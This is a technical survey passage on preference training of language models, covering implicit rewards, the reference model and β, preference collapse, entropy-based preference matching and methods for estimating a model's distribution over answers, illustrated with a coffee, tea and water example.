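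For a long answer, the log-ratio is the sum of its tokens' log-ratios. A single token's log-ratio reflects both the reward for that token and how the token changes the prospects for the rest of the answer. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) describes a similar decomposition for models trained on demonstrations, in which these extra terms cancel between neighbouring tokens. The sum over a whole answer is therefore easier to interpret than the log-ratios of individual tokens.

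### The right reference model

Inversion always yields some reward, because for any two distributions that give every answer a positive probability, some reward would make training turn one into the other. Plausible implicit rewards therefore don't prove that people's preferences produced them. To show that, the reader needs the reference model used in training and the value of β. Training must also have reached the optimum, and the answers must be ones the reference model could have produced.

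The most common obstacle is probably not having the right reference model. Suppose an outsider has only the pretrained model, not the fine-tuned one that preference training started from. The pretrained model gives coffee 0.7, tea 0.2 and water 0.1, so the log-ratios put tea 1.27 above coffee instead of 0.71. The extra 0.56 comes from supervised fine-tuning, which made tea more likely before preference training began.

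Log-ratios add up across training stages, so the log-ratio between a finished model and the pretrained model it started from combines the effects of every stage. Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Reward as the Bridge*, argue that supervised fine-tuning also learns an implicit reward relative to its starting model, although their derivation relies on a particular measure of distance between distributions. The combined log-ratio can show what post-training as a whole favoured, but it cannot separate the labelers' preferences from the habits of the people who wrote the demonstrations unless the developer releases the intermediate checkpoints. A model merged from several specialists may have no single reference model.

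When Rafailov and colleagues lacked the fine-tuned model that belonged with a preference dataset, they trained a substitute on the preferred answers. That is reasonable for DPO, which then uses the substitute as its reference throughout. But an outsider who builds such a substitute after preference training gets a reference whose probabilities are already shifted toward the preferred answers, and will probably underestimate what the training changed.

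Some developers change the reference during training. *ARMOR* (2026) trains a mathematics model with the model's best checkpoint so far as the reference, because penalizing departures from the original base model quickly made performance worse. If the reward and β stay the same, such a reset is fairly harmless for a reader who has only the original reference. A second round of training on the drinks would give coffee 0.32, tea 0.67 and water 0.01. Tea's log-ratio to the original reference would then be 1.42 above coffee's, exactly double the reward difference. The two rounds act like one round with half the β, so the order of the drinks is still correct.

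### Unknown β, or no penalty

A reader who does not know β can still recover the order of the answers and the relative sizes of the gaps between them, but not the strength of each preference. Whatever β was, tea's lead over coffee is about 0.89 times coffee's lead over water. But if the developer used β = 2 and the reader assumes 1, the reader will calculate tea's lead over coffee as 0.355 and predict that 59% of people prefer tea to coffee, instead of 67%. The reader could estimate β from a modest number of comparisons from the same population by choosing the value that best predicts them.

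If training has no penalty, the result depends on the kind of reward. *RL's Razor* (2025) studies pass-or-fail rewards, such as those from a program that checks answers. It shows that, under suitable conditions, policy gradient, a standard reinforcement learning method, converges to the model closest to its starting point (in Kullback–Leibler divergence) among those that always pass. If coffee and tea passed and water failed, an ideal version of this training would give coffee 0.67 and tea 0.33. The ratio to the reference would be 1.11 for both, correctly matching their equal rewards. The trained model's two-to-one preference for coffee would come entirely from the reference.

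With graded rewards and no penalty, the optimum puts all the probability on the best answer and loses the order of the others. Developers stop training before reaching it. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) reports that explicit penalties often change little compared with stopping at a chosen divergence, and that PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, already limits the size of each step. If each step were a small penalised update from the current model, the steps would add up in the same way as the resets above, and stopping after 100 steps would be like one round of training with one-hundredth of each step's β. Real updates only approximate this, but it is a reason to expect the ratios in a model stopped early to still be informative.

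### Training that misses the optimum

Real training does not reach the distribution in the formula. In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) calculated the highest average reward possible at each divergence from the reference model, using only samples from that model. They then trained a small model to summarise Reddit posts and a larger one to answer safely. The algorithms PPO, DPO and GRPO all fell well below the limit at every divergence tested, even after an extensive search for good settings. Sampling many answers and keeping the one with the highest reward came close to the limit, but needed almost 10,000 samples per prompt at the largest divergences.

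This matters for inversion because, by step 3 of the proof, the shortfall in reward at a given divergence equals β times the divergence between the actual model and the optimal one. The log-ratios of a model well below the limit therefore include changes that its reward does not explain. The shortfall measures only an average over answers the model often gives, so the error for a rare answer could be much larger.

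Someone with access to the reward model can check for this problem. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that, at the optimum, the gain in average reward equals β times the sum of the divergences in both directions. In the drinks example, the gain is 0.18 and each divergence is 0.09. If the gain and this product differ, training did not reach the optimum or the assumed β is wrong.

DPO is a special case because it fits the implicit reward itself to the comparisons, so its log-ratios are the fitted reward even if training stopped early. How good the fit is remains uncertain, especially for answers unlike those in the data.

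GRPO, which DeepSeek used for its R1-Zero reasoning model, has a different optimum. It samples a group of answers to a prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, show that this step and the way GRPO computes its penalty replace the exponential factor with another function that increases with an answer's relative reward. The ratio of trained to reference probability still ranks the answers correctly, but log-ratios no longer give reward differences. For large groups, solving their condition for the optimum suggests using the inverse ratio instead, because it falls linearly as the reward rises. They also find that the usual formula would apply if GRPO did not divide by the standard deviation and used the ordinary penalty.

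### Answers the reference model rarely gives

If the reference model gives an answer zero probability, the optimal trained model does too, however much people would like it. A softmax never gives exactly zero, but a tiny probability has nearly the same effect. At β = 1, a drink with a reference probability of one in a million would need a reward about 13 higher than coffee's to become as likely as coffee. Training would hardly ever sample it, so the reward model would rarely score it. The drink's probability might still change because it shares words with other answers, and the log-ratio would then reflect that overlap instead of people's opinion of the drink.

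An answer can also disappear by accident. *ARMOR* notes that the usual penalty applies to unlikely answers the model gives, but does not directly penalize it for dropping valid ones. Dropping water and rescaling the other two drinks would produce a divergence of only 0.11, but the log-ratio for water would be minus infinity, as if people found it infinitely bad. So if a model never gives an answer, that is only weak evidence that people dislike it. The ratio remains useful for answers that both models give fairly often.

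### Closed models

Many commercial models do not provide the probability of a given answer, and their reference models are unavailable. If answers are short, a reader can estimate the probabilities by sampling and counting how often each model gives each answer. This works poorly for long answers because they almost never repeat.

*IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by training a separate network to tell the two models' answers apart. For each prompt, the network receives one answer from the trained model and several from the baseline, and learns to give the trained model's answer the highest score. These scores estimate the log-ratio up to a constant for each prompt, and computing them doesn't require either model's probabilities. The researchers tested the method on models they had trained with five known reward models. The rank correlation between the recovered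 and true rewards was between 0.81 and 0.89, and the two rewards ranked 84% to 88% of pairs the same way. Reducing the number of answer pairs from 50,000 to 5,000 lowered the correlation from 0.89 to 0.79.

These were favourable conditions, since the researchers had the exact baseline and knew how training had worked. Correlations also stay the same when the scale is wrong, so the method leaves β unknown. For most closed models, the best available baseline is an earlier release. Comparing the two would show which answers the newer model favours more, but the differences could come as easily from new pretraining data, demonstrations or filters as from people's comparisons. Without a baseline, coffee's 0.478 could be due to coffee's popularity or to a reference model that mentioned coffee too often.

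## When answer probabilities match shares of preference, and when they collapse

Suppose that 70% of people prefer one answer to another, and that the fitted rewards reproduce this split exactly. The formula for the trained distribution then gives

trained odds = reference odds × (70/30)^(1/β)

The trained model also splits 70–30 between the two answers if β is 1 and the reference model gives them equal probability. Otherwise, the split can be distorted in two ways. First, the reference model's bias carries over. At β = 1, the majority's share falls to 54% if the reference model makes the minority's answer twice as likely as the majority's, and rises to 82% if it does the reverse. Second, a β below 1 exaggerates the majority. If the reference model gives both answers equal probability, β = 0.5 turns 70% into 84%, and β = 0.1 turns it into 99.98%. The two distortions could cancel out, but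 at β = 0.1 the reference model would have to give the majority's answer a probability of only about 1 in 2,000.

### The effect of β

*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) derives the same rule and notes that developers typically choose a β between 0.01 and 0.1. This raises the population's odds to a power between 10 and 100. At β = 0.1, an 80–20 preference becomes a 99.9999% probability of the majority's answer.

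For the drinks, the fitted rewards are 0 for coffee, 0.71 for tea and −0.80 for water, and the trained probabilities are:

| β | Coffee | Tea | Water |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.591 | 0.318 | 0.091 |
| 2 | 0.548 | 0.391 | 0.061 |
| 1 | 0.478 | 0.486 | 0.036 |
| 0.5 | 0.322 | 0.667 | 0.011 |
| 0.1 | 0.002 | 0.998 | 0.000 |

The population is the same in every row. At β = 10, the model's probabilities barely differ from the reference probabilities. At β = 0.1, the model almost always answers "tea", although 51% of people prefer coffee.

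GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) give a more extreme case in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*. If two answers are equally likely under the reference model and their rewards differ by only 0.1, then at β = 0.001, which they describe as a common setting, the answer with the higher reward becomes e^100 times as likely as the other, a factor with 44 digits. They also show that two answers end up equally likely when β equals the difference in their rewards divided by the difference in the logarithms of their reference probabilities. For coffee and tea, this is 0.71/0.69, or about 1.02. A larger β favours the answer that was more likely under the reference model, and a smaller one favours the answer with the higher reward.

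If two answers have equal rewards, their relative odds stay the same as in the reference model, whatever β is. On tasks where a program marks each answer right or wrong, a correct but unusual solution therefore never becomes more likely relative to a correct and common one.

Whether a given β is small depends on the scale of the rewards, since halving both β and the rewards leaves the trained model unchanged. The figures above assume rewards on the Bradley–Terry scale, where a difference of 0.85 means a 70–30 preference. If a reward model's differences were all a tenth of that size, β = 0.1 would be exactly the value needed to match shares of preference.

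Changing the type of penalty helps only partly. Some developers average the divergence over the reference model's answers instead of the trained model's, expecting this to preserve variety. GX-Chen and colleagues show that the optimum is then β × reference(y) / (Λ − reward(y)), where Λ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. For the drinks at β = 0.1, this gives 8% coffee, 91% tea and 1% water, which is less extreme than 99.8% tea but still far from an even split between coffee and tea. Answers with equal rewards keep their reference odds under this penalty too.

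### Collapse with a perfect reward

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) introduced the term "preference collapse" in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* for cases where training virtually eliminates minority preferences. Earlier work had often blamed the reward model, either because one reward cannot represent people who disagree or because it overfits limited data. Xiao and colleagues show that the problem remains even with a perfect reward model.

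They start with training without a penalty, where the model always gives the answer with the highest reward, even if only 51% of labelers prefer it. A penalty is therefore necessary, but the usual one, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, ties the result to an unaligned reference model. If the reference model gives one of two answers nearly all of the probability, the trained model does too, unless the other answer's reward is very much higher. They prove that replacing the Kullback–Leibler divergence with any other member of a broad family, the f-divergences, does not remove this influence.

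For each prompt, they also drew two answers from a reference model, either Llama-2-7B or OPT-1.3B (both small open models), and calculated how the model divided its probability between them. The shares were mostly close to 0 or 1, while the reward model's predicted preferences were much more even. They suspect that differences in length caused this, which is plausible, since 20 extra tokens at a probability of 0.5 each make an answer about a million times less likely.

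These lopsided pairs less clearly show a loss of minority opinions. Any particular wording of a long answer in favour of tea has a tiny probability, but there are very many such wordings, and together they may be quite likely. The probabilities of two particular texts can therefore be extremely unequal even if the model recommends coffee and tea equally often. A small β is a more convincing cause of collapse, because it favours every wording of the better-rewarded drink.

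### An entropy term that matches the reward

Xiao and colleagues then ask what penalty would make the trained model reproduce the reward model's preferences. They define preference matching as giving each answer its Luce share. The derivation looks for an unknown function R of an answer's probability π, to be added to the reward:

1. Training maximises the sum of π_i × (r_i + R(π_i)) over all answers, with probabilities that add up to 1.
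2. At the optimum, moving a little probability from one answer to another gains nothing. So r_i + R(π_i) + π_i R′(π_i) is the same for every answer, where R′ is the derivative of R.
3. If the probabilities are Luce shares, r_i equals log π_i plus a constant. R(π) + πR′(π) must therefore equal −log π plus a constant.
4. The left side is the derivative of πR(π). Integrating both sides and dividing by π gives R(π) = −log π + C₁ + C₂/π.

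The constants C₁ and C₂ do not affect the optimum. C₁ adds the same amount whatever the model does, and C₂/π averages to C₂ times the number of answers, which is also fixed. The remaining term, −log π, averages to the entropy of the distribution, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability across answers. Preference matching therefore maximises the average reward plus the entropy, with no reference model.

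Reinforcement learning has long used entropy bonuses, but usually with an adjustable weight. Here the weight must be exactly 1. With a weight of 0.1, the probabilities would collapse onto tea again, because dividing the rewards by 0.1 magnifies the differences between them, as a small β does.

### From theory to natural text

Without a reference model, nothing keeps the output readable. OPT-1.3B has a vocabulary of 50,272 tokens, so there are about 10^47 strings of ten tokens, nearly all of them gibberish. If all the other strings had equal rewards, one sensible answer would need a reward 108 higher than theirs to get half of the probability. Reward models do not penalise nonsense nearly that heavily, partly because they were trained on hardly any. When Xiao and colleagues trained OPT-1.3B with the plain entropy term, its perplexity (lower generally means more natural text) was over 2,300,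 compared with about 7 after ordinary training. One response they print is just the word "thank" repeated.

They therefore use a conditional version, which applies the entropy term to answers whose reference probability is above a threshold and the ordinary penalty with β = 1 to all others. The optimal probabilities are proportional to the exponentiated rewards above the threshold, but still shrink with the reference probability below it. For the drinks, a threshold of 0.2 would give coffee 0.32, tea 0.66 and water 0.01. Coffee and tea are in the right ratio, but water has almost disappeared because the reference model rarely produced it.

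To test this, Xiao and colleagues trained both models on a public dataset of preferences about helpful and harmless answers. For each test prompt they drew two answers, and compared how the trained model divided its probability between them with the reward model's predicted preference. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two splits, averaged over prompts. These are the settings behind the paper's headline results:

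| | Llama-2-7B, ordinary | Llama-2-7B, conditional | OPT-1.3B, ordinary | OPT-1.3B, conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Divergence from the reward model | 2.23 | 1.57 | 1.16 | 0.68 |
| Average length in tokens | 108 | 254 | 110 | 229 |
| Entropy | 1.05 | 0.79 | 1.85 | 1.71 |
| Perplexity | 4.82 | 5.64 | 6.81 | 7.08 |

The divergence fell by 29% for Llama and 41% for OPT, but it remains large. The best result in the table is close to 0.69, the score of a model that puts all its probability on one of two answers when the reward model is indifferent between them. The OPT result also used β = 0.1. Because the rewards are divided by β, the target preferences at that setting are ten times sharper than the reward model's. Llama's improvement at that setting was smaller, from 1.53 to 1.33.

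In the other rows, the answers became more than twice as long and their entropy fell, which is odd for a method meant to encourage variety. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the method concentrates on answers above the threshold. Another possible explanation is that the longer answers have more total entropy even though each token has less. The reported values are so small that they must be averages per token. The thresholds of 0.1 to 0.5 also make sense only for single tokens, because practically no answer of 100 tokens is that likely. The proof is about whole answers, so it does not directly apply to what they trained.

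### Later tests of entropy terms

These results are from 2024 and come from small models, and later tests of related methods have been mixed. In *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, Çağatan and Akgün (2025) replaced the usual penalty with an entropy term while training Pythia models of three sizes to summarise Reddit posts. They divided the term by the answer's length so that the model could not raise its entropy just by writing more. The 2.8-billion-parameter model did not improve on its starting point at any entropy weight, and its reward rose without its summaries getting better. With the usual penalty, it trained stably even at a learning rate ten times higher. The smallest model improved at a low learning rate, but it did about as well without the entropy term.

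Çağatan and Akgün think this happens because the ordinary penalty grows as the model drifts from the reference model and pulls it back, while an entropy term rewards improbable text without pulling the model back. They ran each setting only once and did not test the conditional version, which keeps the reference model for unlikely answers. Still, their results suggest that the reference model is hard to do without when the reward model is imperfect.

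Slocum and colleagues keep it but weaken its influence. The usual penalty equals β times the cross-entropy with the reference model, which is high when the model gives answers the reference model finds unlikely, minus β times the entropy. Their method, Soft Preference Learning, gives the entropy its own weight, α. The optimal probability is then proportional to

reference(y)^(β/α) × exp(reward(y)/α)

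Setting α equal to β gives ordinary training. With α = 1 and β = 0.1, the drinks get probabilities of 0.31, 0.58 and 0.11, close to the Luce shares. The reference model still has enough influence to suppress gibberish to which it assigns extremely low probability.

They trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model this way and compared it with DPO at various sampling temperatures. For a given quality, the new method gave more varied answers on all nine combinations of three quality measures and three diversity measures. The model's confidence on multiple-choice questions also matched its accuracy more closely. But the best results came from values of α between β and 1, and quality fell as α approached full proportionality. These results support spreading probability more widely than usual, but they don't show that exact matching is a good aim.

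### More than two answers

Even perfect preference matching would not make the model's answers match people's first choices. In the drinks example it gives the Luce shares:

| | Coffee | Tea | Water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference matching | 0.287 | 0.584 | 0.129 |
| People's first choices | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.00 |

If coffee and tea were the only drinks, the shares would be 51% and 49%, as intended. Adding water changes the fitted rewards, and the entropy term makes the model's probabilities follow those rewards even though they no longer describe the population. The model would recommend water one time in eight, although everyone prefers tea to water. About 22% of the probability would have to move to turn the matched distribution into the distribution of people's first choices. The figure is 19% for the reference model before any preference training, and happens to be only 4% after ordinary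 training at β = 1.

The word "matching" overstates what the method does. The method removes distortions that arise after the reward model, and Xiao and colleagues state explicitly that they match the reward model's preferences.

Dropping the reward model does not solve this either. Game-theoretic training optimizes for the distribution that does best in pairwise votes against the strongest opposing distribution. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025) prove in *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* that no smooth way of turning pairwise preferences into the payoffs of such a game can guarantee a unique solution equal to a target such as the Luce shares, even if the Bradley–Terry model holds.

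### Giving good answers equal probability

GX-Chen and colleagues aim for a different distribution, in which all sufficiently good answers are equally likely. Their method, mode-anchored reward augmentation (MARA), changes only the rewards. The developer sets a threshold for a good answer. Among the answers above it, the one with the highest reference probability becomes the anchor, z. Every other good answer y then gets the reward

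reward(z) + β × (log reference(z) − log reference(y))

The added term is larger for answers that the reference model rarely gives, by exactly enough to cancel its leaning.

If the threshold for the drinks is just below 0, coffee and tea both pass, and coffee is the anchor. At β = 0.1, tea's reward changes from 0.71 to 0.07, and the trained model gives coffee and tea 0.5 each and water almost nothing. These probabilities are very close to the shares of people who prefer each drink, but only because people happen to be split almost evenly between coffee and tea. A 90–10 preference would also become 50–50 if both answers passed. The result depends mostly on the threshold, which the developer chooses. With a threshold of 0.5, only tea would pass, and the model would again give tea 99.8%.

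In one experiment, a small Qwen model earned full reward for writing either 1 or 2. Under ordinary training, all but one run ended up producing only one number, usually 1, which the base model already favoured. At the optimum, 1 would still have been more likely than 2, so a run that settled on 2 cannot have reached it, and the training process itself must cause some of the collapse. With MARA, many runs produced the two numbers about equally often. The gains were smaller on open-ended chat prompts, where MARA averaged 4.1 or 4.6 distinct kinds of answer, depending on the penalty, compared with 3.9 to 4.0 for standard algorithms, with standard errors of about 0.25.

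### Treating alignment as learning a distribution

Both remedies start from a target distribution and derive an objective from it. *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization* (2023) had already divided alignment into choosing a target and approximating it. Some of the targets it discusses set a share directly, such as the gender balance of the people a model mentions, and otherwise change the original model as little as possible. A developer could set coffee at 51% and tea at 49% in the same way, but would need a survey to know those numbers.

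In *Alignment as Distribution Learning*, Yun, Kim and colleagues try to learn the target distribution from comparisons, and they object that the standard objective rewards models for becoming deterministic. According to a current version of the paper, *Beyond RLHF* (2025), a fixed β keeps the model tied to the reference model however much data developers collect, but if β shrinks as the data grow, the model collapses onto one answer.

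They assume instead that an ideal language model π* exists and that people choose between answers according to its probabilities:

P(A over B) = π*(A)^γ / (π*(A)^γ + π*(B)^γ)

Three training methods follow from this. The first fits the model's own probabilities to the comparisons, the second fits them to a reward model's predicted preferences, and the third adds an entropy term with weight γ to the usual objective. If the assumptions hold, each method's error shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of comparisons.

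With γ = 1 this is the Luce rule, and the ideal probabilities for the drinks are the Luce shares. With γ = 0.5 they are 0.19, 0.78 and 0.04. Both targets predict exactly the same choices between pairs, so we can't tell which is right from comparisons, however many we collect. A 70–30 preference gives 70–30 probabilities in the ideal model only if γ is 1, but *Beyond RLHF* treats γ as a setting for developers to choose, typically below 1. Whether probabilities should match shares of preference therefore depends on γ instead of β, and the theory doesn't establish which value of γ is right.

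The experiments do not test whether the model's probabilities match how people's preferences are divided, either. In them, a GPT-4 judge preferred summaries by a trained 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model to human-written ones 84% of the time with the added entropy term and 82% without it, which shows that the objective is competitive in quality.

### Where concentration is right

A good objection to all of this is that if one answer is better, a model should give it every time. Suppose 70% of labelers pick the correct answer. A model that matched them would be wrong 30% of the time. An observer who knew that each labeler was independently right 70% of the time would become far more than 70% confident as the votes came in. When one answer leads by ten votes, the odds that it is correct are (70/30)^10. These equal the trained model's odds of giving it at β = 0.1, if the reference model gives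 both answers equal probability. For questions of fact, a small β therefore acts a bit like pooling evidence.

Slocum and colleagues also argue that giving the majority extra weight helps remove noise. Raters disagree on 37% of the comparisons in one of their datasets, and much of this is probably random error. In their mathematics tests, ordinary DPO did best on easy and medium problems. Models with more varied answers did better only on hard problems where they had many attempts, because trying different methods helps there.

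Concentration also keeps a large number of bad answers from outweighing a good one. Suppose people prefer a correct answer to each of 1,000 wrong ones by 99 to 1. The Luce share of the correct answer is only 9%, because the small shares of the wrong ones add up. With β = 0.1 and equal reference probabilities, the correct answer gets practically all of the probability.

How far this reply reaches depends on the question. Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, sort prompts into eight types according to what kind of variety would be useful:

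- "What is the largest Spanish-speaking country?" has one correct answer, so variety would only add errors.
- A mathematics problem also has one correct result, but different methods of reaching it can be helpful.
- "Name one Spanish-speaking country" has many correct answers, and a roll of an imaginary die should come out even, whichever number people like best.
- An encyclopedia question can have answers from different perspectives, as long as they are factual.
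- Design problems, creative writing, and requests for advice or opinions leave the most room for different answers.

The reply covers the first two cases and the factual core of encyclopedia questions, but not the rest, where a minority's choice is usually not a mistake. Xiao and colleagues likewise ask for preference matching only where there is no single correct answer. Ordinary training, however, applies one β to every prompt, so a value small enough to remove labelers' errors about geography will also remove a minority's view of politics. Jain and colleagues propose addressing this after training by classifying each prompt and asking the model for the kind of variety that suits that prompt.

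Even for opinions, a model can represent a divided public by describing the range of views in one answer instead of drawing one view at random. Slocum and colleagues imagine a survey on the best way to reduce income inequality, in which 55% choose a higher minimum wage and the rest divide among three other policies. A model that names the minimum wage 99% of the time almost always leaves out the views of the other 45%. But if its answers matched the survey exactly, each user would still see only one policy, chosen by chance. An answer that explained all four policies and how much support each has would serve users better, and a model could reasonably give that answer every time.

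## How to measure a model's distribution over answers

The calculations so far assume that the model's probabilities are known. In practice, researchers have to estimate them, and the five main methods do not all measure the same thing.

| Method | Input | Output | Needs log-probabilities? | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option letters | A question with lettered options | Probability of each letter | Yes | The model favours a letter or a position |
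| Whole answers | A question and a list of possible answers | Probability of each exact text | Yes | Short answers score higher |
| Free sampling | An open question, asked many times | Share of responses with each meaning | No | Chance, and mistakes in grouping |
| Forced choice | Two answers at a time, asked many times | Share of choices within each pair | No | The model favours the answer in one position |
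| Stated distribution | A question and its options | Percentages that the model writes | No | The model does not answer in those proportions |

### Option letters

The researcher labels the options A, B, C and so on, runs the model once, and reads each letter's probability as the next token. Dividing each probability by their sum gives a distribution over the options. If A has 0.45, B 0.27 and C 0.18, with 0.10 left for all other tokens, the result is 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

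Dividing by the options' total probability hides how small that total was. In *Scoring the Wrong Question*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) quoted a multiple-choice question to a model and asked how many of 100 readers would answer it correctly. The permitted replies were 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, usually began by answering the quoted question instead of making the forecast. In one case the letter A had practically all of the probability, and the five numbers together had about five trillionths. Rescaling those five probabilities still produced an ordinary-looking forecast. Averaged over three Qwen3 models, such forecasts were no better than chance at predicting whether a reader would answer correctly.

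Guo and colleagues recommend adding up the options' probabilities before rescaling them, and treating a total below one half as a warning. One way to raise a low total is to write the start of the model's reply so that a number should come next. When they used "Out of 100 such readers, about", the median total rose above one half in all nine models tested, and the forecasts became somewhat better than chance. A low total does not prove that the scores are useless, because in another of their tests, rescaled scores with tiny totals still distinguished right answers from wrong ones fairly well.

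A space before the answer letter can change the results, because "A" and " A" are different tokens. *Mind the Gap* (2025) found that switching between them changed a large model's accuracy by over 11% on one benchmark, and changed which of 15 models came first on another. It recommends leaving the space out of the prompt and measuring the probability of the token that includes it.

Some commercial services report log-probabilities for only the 20 most likely tokens, so an option can be missing. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) divides the leftover probability equally among the missing options, but gives none of them more than the least likely option that did appear. A stricter limit would be the probability of the 20th token, since a missing option cannot be more likely than that. If no option appears, the procedure assigns them all equal probabilities,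 so a failed measurement looks like an evenly divided opinion.

The most likely letter may also differ from the answer the model would write. *From Retrieval to Weights* (2026) summarises evidence that the most likely first token often disagrees with the model's written answer, especially in models that follow instructions poorly. Researchers can check for this by comparing the two on a sample of questions. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) read the probabilities of two competing words and used them to simulate groups of models. The results agreed closely with experiments in which the models generated the words.

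### Log-probabilities of whole answers

Researchers can score the text of each answer instead of assigning it a letter. They feed each candidate answer to the model and add up the log-probabilities of its tokens.

An answer's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so each extra token can only lower it. At a log-probability of −0.5 per token (a probability of 0.61), 20 extra tokens subtract 10 from the sum, which divides the probability by e^10, or about 22,000. A one-word recommendation of coffee can therefore be thousands of times more probable than a full sentence recommending tea. The model really would produce that exact sentence very rarely, but this doesn't show that it prefers coffee. Tokenizers also add arbitrary differences in length. In the models that *Under the Influence* (2026) tested, "himself" takes two tokens while the other reflexive pronouns take one.

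A common correction divides the summed log-probability by the number of tokens. *Recompute or Reuse?* (2026) does this, and notes that rescaling two such scores gives only a relative preference between two fixed candidates. The correction can overcompensate for length. In a study of recommendation systems, *LBR* (2026) found that it favoured items with long names, because some tokens are almost certain given the earlier ones. Suppose "lapsang souchong" has four tokens with probabilities of 0.01, 0.99, 0.99 and 0.99. The model gives this answer only about 1% of the time, but the average log-probability corresponds to 0.31 per token, so it would outscore a one-token "tea" with a probability of 0.30. Later tokens are also generally more predictable. *Semantic-guided Diverse Decoding for Large Language Model* (2025) reports that the average log-probability rises by about 0.15 for every ten tokens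 after the twentieth.

A length-normalised probability is not the probability that the model produces the response, as *Uncertainty Quantification for Multimodal Large Language Models with Incoherence-adjusted Semantic Volume* (2026) points out. Averaging token log-probabilities may help to rank answers of different lengths, but estimating the distribution requires their sum. Length is less of a problem for the log-ratio of the probabilities under a trained model and its reference model, since a long text is improbable under both.

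The plain sum still covers only one wording of an answer, but the probability of a meaning is the sum of the probabilities of all the texts that express it. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, observed that strings with the same meaning, such as "computer" and "PC", compete for probability. Suppose a model gives "coffee" 0.30, "tea" 0.25 and "a cup of tea" 0.15. A researcher who scored only the single words would put coffee first, although tea has at least 0.40 in total.

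*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) shows that unlisted wordings cannot change which answer leads if the probability outside the list is smaller than the gap between the top two answers. Here "coffee" has 0.30 and "tea" has 0.25, so the gap is 0.05 and the 0.45 outside the list could change the order. If "coffee" had 0.60 and "tea" 0.25, the remaining 0.15 could not. Answers of a sentence or more have too many wordings to list, and nearly all of the probability lies outside any list.

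### Free sampling

To measure the distribution by sampling, the researcher asks an open question many times, groups the responses by meaning, and counts each group. Each wording turns up about as often as its probability implies, so a group's share of the responses approximates the total probability of all its wordings. Sampling works with any system that returns text.

Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Emulate or Estimate?*, used this method on 59 survey questions about economics. They collected 100 responses per question without showing the options, and another language model matched each response to an option or marked it as unusable. To check this model, a member of the research team sorted 200 responses by hand. The model and the team member agreed on 74% of them, with a kappa of 0.66 (kappa corrects for chance agreement; 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement). They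 agreed on 81% of the 146 responses that both could match to an option.

The judge agrees fairly well with the annotator, but its errors can still distort the measured distribution. If the judge mistakes 10% of coffee answers for tea and 10% of tea answers for coffee, a true split of 90 to 10 becomes 82 to 18, which makes the model's answers look more varied than they are. With only one annotator, we also can't tell how many of the disagreements were the judge's errors. A second annotator would show how well people agree with each other.

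Unusable responses add to the uncertainty. In the study by Grief-Albert and colleagues, the judge could use an average of 79% to 87% of responses from models without post-training, depending on the model. If 80% of responses are usable and half of those are "coffee", coffee's share of all responses could be from 40% to 60%, depending on what the unusable ones meant. Researchers should therefore report how many responses they discarded.

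Researchers also have to decide which answers count as the same. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, groups 100 generated answers by meaning and treats "umbrella" and "parasol" as similar, which is fine for a quiz but not for a shop that sells them as different products. Exact matching, the opposite extreme, splits the support for one solution when two programs use the same algorithm with different variable names, as Arzhantsev, Sakhi and Chopin (2026) note in *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening*. Whether "green tea" belongs with "tea" depends on the question, and researchers should decide how to group answers before counting them.

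If a model gives an answer with probability p, that answer's share of n independent samples has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n) from chance alone.

| Draws | Standard error at 50% | Chance of missing a 1% answer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.050 | 37% |
| 250 | 0.032 | 8% |
| 1,000 | 0.016 | 0.004% |

Halving the standard error takes four times as many draws. Estimating the probability of a rare answer is harder. An answer that never appears in 250 draws could still have a probability of about 1.2%, the usual 95% upper limit. In the drinks example at β = 0.1, coffee's probability falls to about 0.002, so most runs of 250 draws would contain no coffee. Sampling would show that coffee had become rare, but the researcher would need its log-probability to say how rare.

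### Forced choice between pairs

A researcher can also show the model two answers and ask it to pick one, as labelers do when they produce training data. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, did this with seven open models and four sets of 50 items, including jokes and moral dilemmas. They presented all 1,225 pairs in each set in both orders and with four wordings of the instructions, sampled several answers in each condition, and discarded any output that named neither item.

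The order of the answers matters because many models favour the answer in one position. Suppose a model picks A 80% of the time when A comes first and 50% of the time when A comes second. Averaging the two orders gives a balanced estimate of 65%. A researcher who always put A first would report 80%, and more draws would not remove the bias. With 100 draws in each order, the balanced estimate has a standard error of about 3 percentage points.

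The average can hide how large the order effect was. A model that always picks the first answer chooses A 100% of the time in one order and never in the other, which averages to 50%, the same as a model that ignores position and has no preference. Reports should therefore give the difference between the two orders, 30 points in the example above, alongside the average.

Wording needs the same treatment. For the jokes, Chawla and colleagues included or left out a sentence telling the model that it was a comedian, and asked it either to "select the funnier one" or to "determine which joke is funnier". They also labelled the items with random letters, since models can favour certain letters regardless of what they stand for. Swapping the order does not remove this bias if each item keeps its letter, so the letters need to change too. Even with the wording and order fixed, some choices still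 formed cycles, which they explain with a mixture of several rankings.

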